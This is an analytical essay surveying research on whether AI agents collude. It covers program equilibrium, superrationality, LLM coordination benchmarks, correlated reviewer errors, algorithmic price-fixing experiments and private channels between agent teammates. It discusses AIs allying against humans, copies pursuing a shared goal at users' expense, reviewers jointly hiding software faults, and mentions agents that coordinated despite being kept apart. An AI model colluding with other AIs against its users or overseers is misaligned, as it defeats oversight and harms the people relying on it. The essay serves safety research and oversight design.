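The agents could not communicate and knew nothing about who the others were. An agent won a round if it made a request and total requests stayed within capacity, or if it made no request and the others' requests exceeded capacity.

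With three agents and a capacity of one unit, any pair can take the prize. At most one agent can win each round. If two agents agree that one will make a request and the other will hold back, one of them always wins, whatever the third does. By taking turns, they could each win half of the rounds and leave the third with nothing. If all three instead made requests at random a third of the time, each would win about 22% of rounds.

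Mori and Johnson ran 43 experiments of 30 to 100 rounds, with 154 agents in total. Larger models overloaded the system in 72.5% of rounds and smaller ones in 53.8%, though the two groups also differed in other ways. Random requests would have overloaded it about 26% of the time with three agents and one unit, and 31% with four agents and two units. Mori and Johnson attribute the overloads to agents reasoning alike from the same history and so making the same choice at the same time. Allied agents in the three-agent game would instead have to make different choices.

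The paper also describes three "tribes" of agents: aggressive (27.3%), conservative (24.7%) and opportunistic (48.1%). A statistical method grouped the agents by similar habits, and members of a tribe didn't necessarily help each other or even play in the same game. Some of the habits may come from the instructions, since Mori and Johnson told some agents they were cautious and others they were optimistic.

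The experiment is therefore weak evidence about alliances. An agent that held back and saw one request couldn't tell which of the others had made it, so it would have struggled to find a partner or notice a betrayal. Communication may help. Mori and Johnson cite an earlier experiment by Takata and colleagues in which twenty language-model agents could talk while playing a version of the game, and they formed social groups. They also cite Huynh and colleagues, who found that language models in repeated games tended to defect as the end approached, which would make an alliance less stable if its members knew which round was last.

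The board game Diplomacy is closer to the situation of H, A and B, because its seven players negotiate in private and no promise is binding. To test the predictions about coalitions, an experimenter would have to vary the players' strengths and record both the alliances they form and those they refuse. If B refused A's offer to join in removing H because B expected to be removed next, that refusal would not appear in a record of completed alliances.

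## Whether similar AIs can coordinate beyond ordinary incentives

In the coalition models, alliances often fail because nobody can make a binding promise. Some writers on AI risk think AIs could overcome this problem because they may be copies of one another, may read each other's code, or may jointly build a successor that serves them both.

A single prisoner's dilemma is enough to examine these ideas. Two AIs, A and B, decide at the same time whether to keep to a joint plan (cooperate) or break it (defect), and they never meet again. A's payoff is listed first.

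| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Ordinary incentives favour defection, because A gets more by defecting whatever B does (5 against 3, or 1 against 0).

### Copies with the same goal

The dilemma disappears if both AIs want the same outcome. Suppose each cares only about the total number of points. If A cooperates, the total rises from 5 to 6 when B cooperates and from 2 to 5 when B defects, so A should cooperate either way. In this game, an AI that cares more about its own points will still cooperate whatever the other does, as long as it gives the other's points more than two-thirds of the weight it gives its own.

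Copies of a model don't necessarily share goals. They have the same weights, but their goals may also depend on their instructions. Suppose a buyer and a seller use copies of one model to negotiate a price. If training has left the model with a strong goal of its own, such as keeping that model in use, both copies may pursue it at their users' expense. If training has taught it to do its best for whichever user it has, the copies have the same disposition but opposed goals. Even if both copies have the goal "get the highest score", they can still be opposed, because each has its own score.

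Knowing that two AIs have similar designs doesn't tell us whether each is trying to maximise their combined payoff or only its own. Kokotajlo's estimate that roughly ten minds would decide almost everything depends on copies of the same AI sharing a goal that outweighs their instructions. A developer could test for such a goal by offering one copy a gain at another's expense, though a copy that recognised the test might hide its preference.

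### Reading each other's code

AIs with different goals might still cooperate if each can see how the other will choose. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) studies games in which each player submits a computer program that can read the other player's program before acting. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs in which neither player could gain by submitting a different one.

His best-known program cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of it and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, each gets 3. A player who submits a different program instead faces defection and gets at most 1. Cooperation is therefore an equilibrium even though the players meet only once and can't punish each other later.

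Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) shows that if a pair of fixed choices is a Nash equilibrium of the original game, it is still one when players submit programs that make those choices. Tennenholtz also proved a folk theorem for program games. When players can read each other's code, as when they are patient in a repeated game, many outcomes are possible, but this doesn't determine which one occurs.

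The exact-copy test is also fragile, because an extra space in one program is enough to make both defect. Other researchers have proposed a program that cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. Two such programs cooperate with each other, even though each one's choice depends on the other's, because of Löb's theorem in logic. By this theorem, a formal system that can prove "if X is provable, then X is true" can also prove X. Let X be the statement that both programs cooperate. If X were provable, each program would find the proof and cooperate, which would make X true. The theorem then implies that X is provable, so both programs cooperate.

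In *Robust program equilibrium* (2019), Oesterheld proposed a program that needs no proofs. It cooperates with a small probability, say 5%, and otherwise runs the opponent's program and copies the result. When two of these programs meet, they keep running each other until one run hits the 5% case and cooperates, which takes 20 runs on average. Each earlier run then copies that choice. An opponent that always defects gets an average payoff of only 1.2, compared with 3 for cooperating. Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move. In *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria of the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2022), he showed that it also cooperates with programs that look for proofs, so two developers wouldn't have to choose the same design.

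Coordinating through simulation is harder in larger groups. With three players, each program has to simulate two others, and Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) point out in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that the simulations then multiply. Even with the 5% chance that a program doesn't simulate the others, each simulation starts 1.9 more on average, which makes over 600 at the tenth level.

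All these schemes require each AI to see the program that will actually decide, including its instructions. Each AI also needs enough computing power to analyse or run that program, and some assurance that nobody will replace it after the inspection. An operator controls most of these conditions. Two reviewers that see only each other's verdicts can't use any of these schemes.

### Merging goals

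In *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans*, Ruthenis also describes how AIs could divide the gains without relying on each other's restraint. They would build a successor whose values are a weighted sum of their own, then hand it all their resources. They couldn't do this while people were still in charge, but expecting to do it later would give them more reason to cooperate now.

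Each AI would have to state its own goals precisely and check that the successor had the agreed ones. Ruthenis concedes that an AI might sabotage the successor in its own favour, and suggests that the AIs could use cryptography to approve only a successor with the promised values.

Even an honest merger may not produce a compromise. Suppose AIs A and B each value resources in proportion to the amount they get. If their successor gives A's goal 51% of the weight, it will spend everything on that goal, because each unit counts for slightly more there. If each AI instead values its share by the square root of its size, the same weights give A about 52% of the resources. To reach a compromise, AIs with proportional values would have to add a fixed division or a coin flip, and they would still have to bargain over the terms.

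### Reasoning that a twin will choose alike

In 1983 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter proposed that players need none of these mechanisms if they know they are equally rational. He argued that they should expect to reach the same answer, so they should compare only the outcomes in which everyone chooses alike. Each player gets 3 if everyone cooperates and 1 if everyone defects, so they should cooperate. Hofstadter called this superrationality.

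He tried the idea on twenty acquaintances, using the payoffs in the table. Each made a single choice to cooperate or defect, which applied to their games with all nineteen others. Fourteen defected and earned 43 points each, while the six who cooperated earned 15 each. Had everyone cooperated, each would have earned 57.

A similar argument can work for players who aren't exact twins. Suppose that whichever choice A makes, it expects B to match it with probability p. Cooperating then pays 3p on average, because A gets 3 if B matches and nothing otherwise. Defecting pays 1 × p + 5 × (1 − p), or 5 − 4p. Cooperating is better if

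3p > 5 − 4p,

which means p > 5/7, or about 71%. With the payoffs of the two software reviewers in the one-off game, the threshold for joint silence is 2/3.

The argument works only if B's choice varies with A's. If B cooperates 80% of the time whatever A does, A still does better by defecting, averaging 4.2 instead of the 2.4 it would get by cooperating.

A causal decision theorist, who judges an action only by what it brings about, rejects the argument even for an exact twin. The two AIs choose separately, so A's choice has no effect on B's. If B cooperates with probability q, A's expected payoff is 3q from cooperating and 5q + (1 − q), or 4q + 1, from defecting, so defecting is better for every q. The causal theorist accepts that A's defecting is evidence that B defects too, but doesn't count this as a reason to cooperate, because cooperating wouldn't make B cooperate. Someone who reasons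 from evidence replies that twins who think this way reliably end up with 1 each instead of 3.

*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) considers cooperation between similar agents from the designers' point of view. If other agents respond to how similar an agent is to them, its design affects what they do. This can give a designer a reason to build an agent that cooperates, without settling what an agent should do once it faces a copy of itself.

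Ruthenis extends superrationality to AIs that start out different. He argues that poor reasoners are each biased in their own way, while good reasoners converge on the same methods, so superintelligences could predict one another by examining their own thinking. He compares them to two criminals who know each other so well that they invent the same alibi in separate interrogations. People would be in the position of a third criminal, whom the other two barely know and who looks like the liar because he tells a different story.

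But good reasoners choose the same action only if they have the same goals and are in the same situation, and Ruthenis is describing AIs with different goals. Reasoning the same way would help them predict each other, but an AI can also use an accurate prediction to exploit its opponent. The argument also depends on the best reasoners siding with Hofstadter against the causal theorist, which is the point in dispute. And even if every AI wants a deal, reasoning alike isn't enough to settle which of many possible deals to choose.

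### Paulson's doubts

In an online discussion, Jonathan Paulson asked why AIs should coordinate better with each other than with people, or better than people do among themselves. He finds it increasingly plausible that AIs won't have explicit goals, and if they don't, the claim that they could merge their goals is not much more convincing than the same claim about people. He compares AIs reading each other's source code to people trying to coordinate by looking at each other's brain scans, because a reader can tell little from the numbers in a neural network about what it will do without much better tools for interpreting them. Cooper and colleagues note a related problem for programs that look for proofs, since proving anything about a large neural network may be difficult or impossible. Paulson doesn't think similar training is enough either, because people resemble each other even more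 than AIs do.

An AI could run a copy of the other, as Oesterheld's program does, instead of trying to interpret it. Paulson expects AIs to find this hard for the same reasons people do. The copy may cooperate because it suspects it is in a test, while the original may still defect outside the test.

The best answer he received was that AIs might change themselves. An AI that keeps improving itself may end up with stable, explicit goals, because these protect it from drift and manipulation and make deals easier. AIs without such goals could still negotiate to create a successor that embodies a compromise, which the participant compared to people having and raising children together, but with fewer resources and better results. This is a reasonable answer for AIs far more capable than today's, but it gives little reason to expect current models to make such deals. Another participant expected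 intelligent enough AIs to notice the gains and overcome the obstacles, which assumes that intelligence can remove those obstacles.

Someone else asked what would happen if the AIs were billions of copies of the mathematician John von Neumann, and the copies decided they should be in charge. The reply was that the copies wouldn't decide anything collectively. Cooperating even with a near-copy of yourself isn't trivial, and like the lawyers with different clients, most copies would probably end up working with the people who had created them or worked with them most closely.

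### Matching a partner's choice

Researchers have measured how well current language models coordinate when, unlike the agents that attacked Hugging Face, they can't send each other messages.

*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 20 models on questions that earlier researchers had put to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. In the main version, two players each choose from a list and score only if they choose the same option. The researchers measured coordination by multiplying the chance that two randomly drawn players match by the number of options. Random choice gives about 1, and perfect agreement on a question with five options gives 5.

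On the Amsterdam questions, people scored 1.85, Meta's Llama models 2.24 and Alibaba's Qwen models 1.92. On the Nottingham questions, the scores were 2.18, 2.50 and 2.14. According to the paper's text, people did clearly better in Nottingham, but the Llama score seems to contradict this, so it is unclear who did better there. Models from the same family matched each other more often than models from different families did. Mixing people with OpenAI's GPT-oss-120B lowered the score by 0.54 in Amsterdam and 0.87 in Nottingham compared with people alone. This gives some support to the idea that people would be the odd ones out, although telling the model to think like someone from the same city reduced the loss.

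The models' mistakes were often strange. When asked to choose the same year as each other from 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000, most people chose 2000, but many models chose 1979 because it is the only prime number. More reasoning didn't help GPT-oss-120B, which often wrote a long justification and then picked the first option, although the researchers had shuffled the list.

Players in these games gain nothing by failing to match, so the scores measure skill at coordinating but don't measure whether a model would give up a gain to cooperate. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) included games in which a player can gain by defecting. They told thirteen models that the other player was running the same model, and had each pair play once. A score of 0 means the pair did as well as in the worst symmetric equilibrium, and a score of 1 means it reached the best joint outcome.

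Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 1.00 in five of the seven types of two-player game. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86 in four types, but only 0.47 to 0.60 in the other three, which included the prisoner's dilemma. Most of the eleven smaller models scored between 0.2 and 0.65 in the prisoner's dilemma. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, two players can score 0.5 in that game even if each cooperates only 38% of the time, independently of the other.

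Many of the high scores don't show coordination beyond ordinary incentives. In several of the games, the best joint outcome is a Nash equilibrium, so a pair can beat the baseline by picking a better equilibrium. The prisoner's dilemma is a stricter test, but Sinishaw and colleagues didn't compare these results with games in which the models believed their partner was a stranger, so it's unclear whether the models cooperated because they recognised a twin or because they cooperate with everyone. An operator worried about collusion needs to know which, since using different models would prevent only cooperation between twins.

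### Splitting roles

Being alike is a handicap in games that reward players for choosing differently. Suppose two identical agents have to take different roles, and each takes the first role with probability q, independently of the other. They succeed with probability 2q(1 − q), which is never more than 50%. If they only had to match, they could succeed every time by choosing the same fixed role. Three identical agents that need three different roles succeed at most about 22% of the time, and four agents that need four roles at most about 9%.

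Several of the smaller models in Sinishaw and colleagues' study scored below −0.5 in such games, close to the worst possible outcome, because both copies kept making the same choice. GPT-5.6 Luna did well. Identical agents in identical positions couldn't do that reliably, so its copies probably used some difference between their positions, such as which one was player 1.

Aharon and colleagues also tested a game in which two players sit at different squares on a board and assign each of several discs to one player or the other. If they assign a disc to the same player, that player gets its value. If they disagree, both receive a penalty. The obvious rule is to give each disc to the nearer player. GPT-oss-120B, playing against choices recorded from people, behaved much like an agent following this rule. The model and its human partner together earned about 61 points, compared with 51 for two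 people.

Reviewers can hide a software fault by all staying silent, so they only need to make the same choice. A plan in which one reviewer distracts the manager while another alters the records requires them to take different roles. An operator that gives its agents numbers or job titles, usually for good reasons, also gives them the difference they would need to divide those roles.

Larger groups also did worse. Sinishaw and colleagues put four to six agents into two teams. When each agent had three actions to choose from, most models scored below 0 in nearly every type of game, and the highest score was 0.24. The researchers left Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna out of these games because of the cost, so the results don't show how stronger models would do in groups.

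### Guessing a copy's convention

Copies can also fail to coordinate because they don't know their own habits. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) uses a game in which Alice sees either a cat or a dog and can turn on a light for Bob, who is behind a wall and can't see the animal. They win 10 points if Bob guesses the animal correctly and lose 10 if he doesn't. Alice can also give up 5 points to remove the wall, which guarantees them a total of 5. Signalling with the light works only if both players know whether it means "cat" or "dog", and they have had no chance to agree on this.

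The researchers asked five models to write programs that could play both roles. They then paired Alice from one program with Bob from another.

| Model | Both roles from one program | Two programs by the same model | Programs by different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 9.58 | 9.54 | −3.03 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10.00 | 10.00 | −1.63 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 10.00 | 3.33 | 0.68 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.00 | −3.33 | 0.26 |
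| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9.17 | −7.50 | 1.20 |
| Average | 9.75 | 2.41 | −0.51 |

Separately written programs by the same model coordinated well for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, but scored worse than random guessing for Claude Opus 4.5. The individual scores in the middle column are rough because each model had only three pairs of programs. Different models could sometimes find a shared convention, and their programs averaged 9.53 out of 10 in a card game where putting the labels in alphabetical order suggested a natural code.

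Hayler and colleagues also had models play directly, without writing a program. GPT-5.2 did worse when told that its partner was an identical instance. As Alice, it removed the wall only about 5% of the time, down from about 75%. Otherwise, it acted as if it and its copy had a convention when they didn't, turning on the light whichever animal it saw, which gave Bob no information.

Among newer models with high reasoning effort, Claude Opus 5 removed the wall 74% of the time, Grok 4.5 49% and GPT-5.6 Sol 11%. A short shared instruction to avoid arbitrary conventions worked better than similarity. With it, every pairing of four models scored exactly 5, though each pairing played only five games. People who worry about AIs coordinating should therefore consider the AIs' shared instructions as well as whether they are copies.

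### Mistakes in common

Models that can't reliably coordinate may still make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared more than 350 models on two public leaderboards and a job-applicant screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models picking wrong answers at random on a four-option question would agree a third of the time. Models with the same developer or architecture had more similar errors, but so did larger and more accurate models from different developers.

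When a safety calculation multiplies the reviewers' error rates, the relevant number is the chance that a second model errs when the first does, which the 60% figure does not measure.

Two accurate models often agree because both are usually right. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) introduced a measure of similarity that corrects for this agreement. The paper found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable, and that a model used as a judge gives higher scores to models that resemble it, even after accounting for their accuracy.

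Both findings can easily look like collusion. Suppose two reviewers approve the same faulty release and give the same false explanation for a warning in the test results. They may have learned the same mistake from similar training data, but an investigator might suspect that they had agreed on a story. A reviewer that favours code by a writer similar to itself can also look as if it is protecting an ally.

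The company can convince one reviewer that the other will report the fault. It can also give each reviewer the file alone, with no sign that another AI wrote it or will check it. A reviewer that still makes the mistake probably has a blind spot.

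## What pricing algorithms and language-model sellers do

Collusion is easier to judge between sellers than between reviewers, because economists can calculate what sellers would charge if they competed. It is hard to tell whether two reviewers colluded if nobody knows what each would have done without the other.

Many of the experiments use the same market, in which two sellers offer similar products that each cost $1 to make. If each seller picks its best price for a single round, given the other's price, both charge about $1.47, the competitive price. A monopolist that owned both products would charge about $1.92. Researchers can measure collusion by how far prices rise from the competitive price toward the monopoly price, so sellers that both charge $1.70 are about halfway. The share is higher when measured in profits. At $1.70, the sellers earn about 71% of the extra profit that a monopolist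 could make, because profits change little near the monopoly price.

A high price can also be a mistake. A seller that has never tried a lower price may keep charging a high one even if the lower one would earn more. To tell collusion from error, researchers have to find out what happens when one seller cuts its price.

### Programs that learned to punish

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, ran that test on programs that use Q-learning, a simple method of learning by trial and error. Each program chose from 15 prices and remembered only the two prices from the previous round, so it could face 15 × 15 = 225 situations. It kept an estimate of the long-run profit from each price in each situation, or 3,375 estimates in all. After every round it updated the estimate for the price it had just charged:

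new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit + δ × best estimate in the next situation).

Here α sets how fast the program learns, and δ is the discount factor, 0.95. The program usually chose the price with the highest estimate but sometimes picked one at random, less often over time. Nobody told the programs to collude, and they couldn't send each other messages.

Once prices had settled, the two sellers earned an average of 85% of the extra profit over 1,000 sessions. With other learning speeds and rates of experimentation, they earned between 70% and 90%.

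Calvano and colleagues then forced one program to cut its price for one round before letting it return to its learned strategy. If both had been charging $1.78, the other program dropped its price to about $1.54 in response, whether the forced cut was large or small. Prices usually recovered within five to seven rounds. Cheating lowered the cheater's long-run profit by 3 to 4% on average and was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases. After a small forced cut, both programs went below the price of the cut before they recovered, which is consistent with punishing cheating but not with merely drifting back to their usual price.

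The programs also priced almost competitively when punishment couldn't work. With a discount factor of 0.35, the sellers earned only 16% of the extra profit, and the short list of permitted prices may explain most of that. Adding sellers weakened collusion but didn't end it. Three sellers earned 64% of the extra profit, and four earned 56%.

Evidence from real markets is thinner. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of German petrol stations by Assad and co-authors, which found that pricing algorithms raised margins only where all the local competitors used them. This fits collusion, because software that merely helped each station find a better price should have raised its margins whether or not its rivals used it. But margins alone don't show whether the stations punished price cuts. Fish and colleagues cite another study, by Adams and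 co-authors, in which firms that adopted AI pricing increased their markups faster than others, though those firms might have done so without it.

### The sceptics' case

Q-learning is slow. In a typical setting, Calvano's programs needed 850,000 rounds to settle, which would take about 19 months if sellers changed prices every minute and 97 years if they changed them every hour. Fish and colleagues cite den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, among others, for the objection that firms wouldn't adopt such programs because training is slow and expensive and competitors could easily exploit the trained programs.

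Calvano and colleagues reply that profits start to rise long before the programs settle, and that firms could train them in simulations first. They also found little room to exploit a program that had finished learning. But a program trained in a simulation has learned to collude with a particular partner. When Calvano and colleagues paired trained programs with new partners, the sellers' share of the extra profit fell from 85% to about 20%. It then rose again, though not quite to its old level, in less than a tenth of the original 850,000 rounds. With prices changing every minute, a tenth of those rounds would take about two months.

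The outcome also depends on settings unrelated to the market. Keppo and colleagues cite several researchers, including Abada and Lambin, who found that small details of a program, such as its rule for trying new prices, can change the result. A prediction that "algorithms will collude" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which algorithms and how their owners set them up.

The most serious objection is that the programs have failed to learn to compete, rather than learned to collude. In 2008, Waltman and Kaymak found that Q-learning sellers produced less than the competitive amount, which keeps prices high. They produced even less when they had no memory and were set to maximize only the current round's profit. Such sellers can't punish a rival for an earlier move, and the prospect of later punishment can't affect their choices, so collusion can't explain their behaviour.

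The forced price cuts answer this objection well in Calvano's main experiment. In about half the sessions, neither program could have earned more by changing its strategy, and across all sessions a program gave up only 0.2% of its profit on average by not playing its best strategy. But the answer is weaker in one variation, where a seller entered and left the market at random. The sellers still earned more than half of the extra profit, although punishments were mild and cheating was often profitable. Fewer than 10% of those sessions reached an equilibrium, so at least some of the high prices look like failed learning.

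### Language models as sellers

Language models avoid the problem of slow learning because they are already trained when sellers start using them. Airlines including Delta and Virgin Atlantic have adopted generative AI pricing tools, as has Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu.

Fish and colleagues put two agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4 in Calvano's market for 300 rounds. Each agent saw the prices of the last 100 rounds, its own sales and profits, and the notes it had written to itself. Neither knew that its rival was an AI, and the two could communicate only through their prices.

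The researchers tested two instructions in 21 runs each. Both made long-run profit the top priority. The first then repeated that the agent shouldn't do anything to undermine profit, while the second mentioned that a price below the competitor's usually sells more. Agents given the first instruction earned close to the monopoly profit. Those given the second charged $1.69 on average, about halfway between the competitive and monopoly prices. Whenever the researchers asked, agents in both groups answered that lower prices sell more, so the second instruction didn't give them new information.

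When the two kinds of agent competed, the one with the second instruction charged less and earned more than its rival. A firm that cares only about its own profit may therefore have a reason to choose the second, more competitive instruction.

In another variation, Fish and colleagues told the agents that earlier profit is always better than later profit, which should make collusion harder. Prices barely changed, but this is a weak test because the agents weren't told how much better earlier profit is. An agent with a discount factor of 0.95 also prefers earlier profit, yet is easily patient enough to collude in this market.

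To test whether the prospect of retaliation affected the agents' prices, the researchers went back to earlier points in the runs and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent's next price was about 4 cents higher on average. Sentences about undercutting the competitor lowered it by about the same amount. The agents' written plans therefore affect their prices, and some of those plans concern how the rival will react. But only 221 of the 88,419 sentences in the original plans were about avoiding a price war.

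Their evidence that the agents punish price cuts is less convincing. When a rival lowered its price by 10 cents, agents with the first instruction lowered theirs by about 1 cent in the next round, and those with the second by about a fifth of a cent. Fish and colleagues consider this consistent with rewards and punishments, but ordinary competition also makes sellers follow each other's cuts. A seller that chose its best price against the rival's last one would respond with a cut of about 4 cents. Calvano's programs dropped their price by 24 cents in response to cuts of any size, which is much harder to explain as ordinary competition.

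Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment in February 2026 with GPT-5.2 and the first instruction. The average price was $1.79, or 71% of the way to the monopoly price, but the agents earned only 43% of the extra profit. If both sellers had always charged the same price as each other, between the competitive price of $1.47 and the monopoly price of $1.92, an average of $1.79 would have earned them at least 71%. Some pairs must therefore have charged more than a monopolist would, or prices that were far apart. Both reduce profits, so the average price overstates how well the sellers colluded.

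### Dividing markets and rigging auctions

Sellers can also collude by staying out of each other's markets. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (Lin, Ojha and colleagues, 2024), two firms each chose how much of two products to make. Each product's price was 100 minus half its total quantity. Each firm could make one product for 40 a unit and the other for 50. The firms couldn't communicate and didn't know that the game would end after 50 rounds. The study tested six models, each paired with itself.

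Each firm's own incentives already favour some specialisation. In the equilibrium of a single round, a firm sells 64% of the product it makes more cheaply, at a price of about 63, whereas a monopolist would charge 70. In a GPT-4.1 run that the paper presents as typical, each firm completely gave up the product that costs it more to make. Consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers were willing to pay and what they paid, fell to 73% of its competitive level, which corresponds to a price of about 69.

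The firms never returned to a market they had left. If both had charged the monopoly price, each would have earned 1,800 a round and could have added about 200 by returning to the other's market. Lin and colleagues suggest, from the absence of re-entry, that the agents understood that a return would provoke retaliation. But the agents may have stayed out without that understanding, and a forced re-entry would have given stronger evidence. Many of the models divided the markets, but only a few also restricted output enough to hurt buyers. A firm that sticks to the product it makes best doesn't harm anyone unless it also raises the price.

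In auctions, a single sentence in the instructions mattered even more. Fish and colleagues had two GPT-4 agents, again unable to message each other, bid repeatedly for an item they valued equally. The highest bidder won and paid its bid. Competing agents would bid the full value and earn nothing, while colluding agents could bid almost nothing and each earn half the value on average. Agents reminded that lower winning bids bring higher profits earned 11.5% of the value, or about 23% of what perfect collusion would have paid. Agents reminded that higher bids win more often earned 0.6%, close to the competitive result.

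Some other experiments let agents talk. Cahyono cites work by Agrawal and co-authors on double auctions, in which buyers and sellers both submit offers. The sellers could chat, and they coordinated less when they were monitored and their messages were restricted. Fish and colleagues mention a 2026 test by the company Andon Labs in which language models running businesses used the available channels to collude. High prices in markets where agents couldn't talk therefore don't show how much such agents could collude if they communicated, but they are better evidence of what happens without an agreement.

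### Sellers that differ

Most of these experiments pair a model with itself and give both copies the same information. Keppo and colleagues changed these conditions one at a time. They used a version of DeepSeek-R1 in Calvano's market, with ten runs of up to 1,000 rounds for each condition. The agents exchanged no messages. Patient agents had a discount factor of 0.95, and impatient ones had a factor of 0.

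The table converts the average prices into shares of the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices.

| Sellers | Average price | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Two patient agents | $1.80 | 74% |
| Two impatient agents | $1.47 | 0% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | $1.78 | 68% |
| One patient, one impatient | $1.62 | 33% |
| Only one sees the other's past prices | $1.58 | 24% |
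| Language model and a Q-learning program that keeps learning | $1.58 | 25% |
| Language model and a Q-learning program that has stopped learning | $1.51 | 8% |
| Three patient agents | $2.00 | 100% |
| Four patient agents | $1.63 | 42% |
| Five patient agents | $1.51 | 26% |

Prices never settled in the two mixed groups with Q-learning programs or in the group of five, so those rows use the lowest price in the final round.

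Keppo and colleagues use $1.47 as the competitive price however many sellers there are, and report prices 11% above it with four sellers and 3% above it with five. But the competitive price falls as more sellers enter. If the rest of the market stayed the same, it would be about $1.33 with four sellers and $1.31 with five, so prices were about 23% and 15% above the competitive level. The monopoly price rises with the number of products, and for three it is exactly $2.00, which is what the three sellers charged. Adding sellers eventually weakened collusion, but less than the paper's percentages suggest, and going from two sellers to three didn't help buyers.

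A difference in patience or information between the sellers more than halved the share of the gap, but a difference in model size hardly changed it, because the larger model set the price and the smaller one followed. This took 458 rounds, compared with 195 between equals. A company that buys a smaller model to review a larger one can't assume that the difference in size will prevent them from coordinating.

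Instructing agents not to collude might be an easier safeguard, but the evidence that it works is mixed. Keppo and colleagues found that agents running on GPT-5-mini responded to such instructions. Cahyono cites an experiment with firms that chose quantities, where a rule in the prompt was unreliable but an enforced rule worked. Cahyono also cites research showing that one seller can break up collusion among algorithms by using a "no-regret" strategy, which in the long run does at least as well as any single fixed price would have.

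### How much the incentives explain

In nearly all of these experiments, prices were higher than the incentives of a single round would produce. The clear exceptions were the pairs of impatient agents and the bidders reminded that higher bids win, who came very close to competing.

Most of the sellers expected to meet again, however. Calvano and colleagues calculate that two sellers in their market could sustain the monopoly price with a discount factor of about 0.4. Their study and the one by Keppo and colleagues both used 0.95, which makes sellers much more patient than that. Anyone who expected such patient sellers to charge high prices would have been right in most of these studies, though the sellers' incentives also allowed competition.

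Repeated play can't explain all of the high prices. In one of Keppo's runs, a patient agent charged about $1.65 and an impatient one about $1.60. The impatient agent had no reason to fear punishment, and its best price was about $1.55. It would have earned only about 1% more at that price, so the mistake was easy to miss. Small errors like this can raise prices without any understanding between the sellers.

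Strong collusion also appeared mostly under favourable conditions. The typical experiment has two copies of one model with the same instructions, and each sees the other's price after every round. Almost all of these conditions would count as helpful to collusion on Drexler's list. When Keppo and colleagues mixed the sellers or added more, six of the eight groups crossed less than half of the gap. Sellers in real markets often differ in several ways at once, which would probably weaken collusion further, though they may also be able to talk to each other.

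Collusion in the strict sense requires high prices to depend on the particular partner, and it's also unclear how much they do. Cahyono tried to find out by running Fish's pricing market with GPT-6-Luna, planning to see whether established collusion would persist. The trial gave no usable answer because new agents didn't compete by default, so replacing a seller with a new agent might not lower prices.

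## What language-model agents do when they work together

Collusion is harder to recognise among agents on one team than among sellers. Sellers should compete, so a price above the competitive level is at least some evidence of collusion. Two agents plotting against their teammates can look a lot like two agents dividing up the work, since teammates are supposed to cooperate. Most of the evidence comes from small experiments in which researchers control what the agents can gain. The exception is the attack on Hugging Face, where more than a thousand agents worked together although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart.

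### A private channel for two teammates

Nakamura and colleagues used tasks such as dividing software jobs among a team. Each agent knows its own cost for each job. The agents discuss who should do what, then each picks one job or none. The team's score rises with the number and importance of the jobs it takes on, and falls with their cost and with every duplicate pick. In the main experiment, two randomly chosen agents also get the private channel, with no hint that they should use it against the team.

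To measure whether the pair gains, the researchers calculate how many more points each agent could have earned by choosing differently while everyone else's choices stayed the same. If the two agents each missed out on 1 point and their teammates missed out on 4 on average, the pair's advantage is 3. A weakness of this measure is that two agents that use their channel only to avoid claiming the same job will also miss out on less, even if nobody else loses anything.

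The pair's advantage rose in 11 of the 19 models (58%), and chance alone would produce at least that many rises about a third of the time. The paper's significance tests compare each model's results on the same ten problems with and without the channel. The advantage rose by an average of 0.31 points (95% confidence interval −0.52 to 1.19), and a rise that large would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. The rating for collusive talk rose by 0.51 on a scale of 0 to 5 (interval 0.35 to 0.71), which is very unlikely to be due to chance.

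So the channel changed how the agents talked, but there is no good evidence that it changed what they got. It's also unclear how much of the talk was collusive. The rating averages the answers to three questions, and on one of them a score of 2 already means "mild coordination that could be normal cooperation". Agents with one more place to talk will probably coordinate more, and that alone might raise the average by half a point. Nakamura and colleagues accept that they can't fully separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of extra communication. A second channel that the whole team can read would be a useful comparison.

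They also tested one model, GPT-4.1-mini, on 50 problems. Its pairs gained a statistically significant 2.18 points on average (interval 0.07 to 4.30). But the researchers picked this model because it showed a large gain on the first ten problems. Those ten seem to be among the 50, so chance may have inflated the average.

### Collusion on paper

In another version, Nakamura and colleagues instructed the two agents to maximise their joint reward. The pair's advantage then rose in 15 of the 19 models, which would happen by chance only about 1% of the time. The rating for collusive talk also rose by at least a point in 15 models. But agents from the models that talked most about colluding did not clearly gain the most.

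One reason is what the researchers call "collusion on paper", where agents write messages planning to collude but often don't follow through. Pairs running on the model Kimi K2 tried to collude but made no significant gain. They did no better when the researchers let them choose first, so they were passing up better choices rather than losing the best jobs to their teammates.

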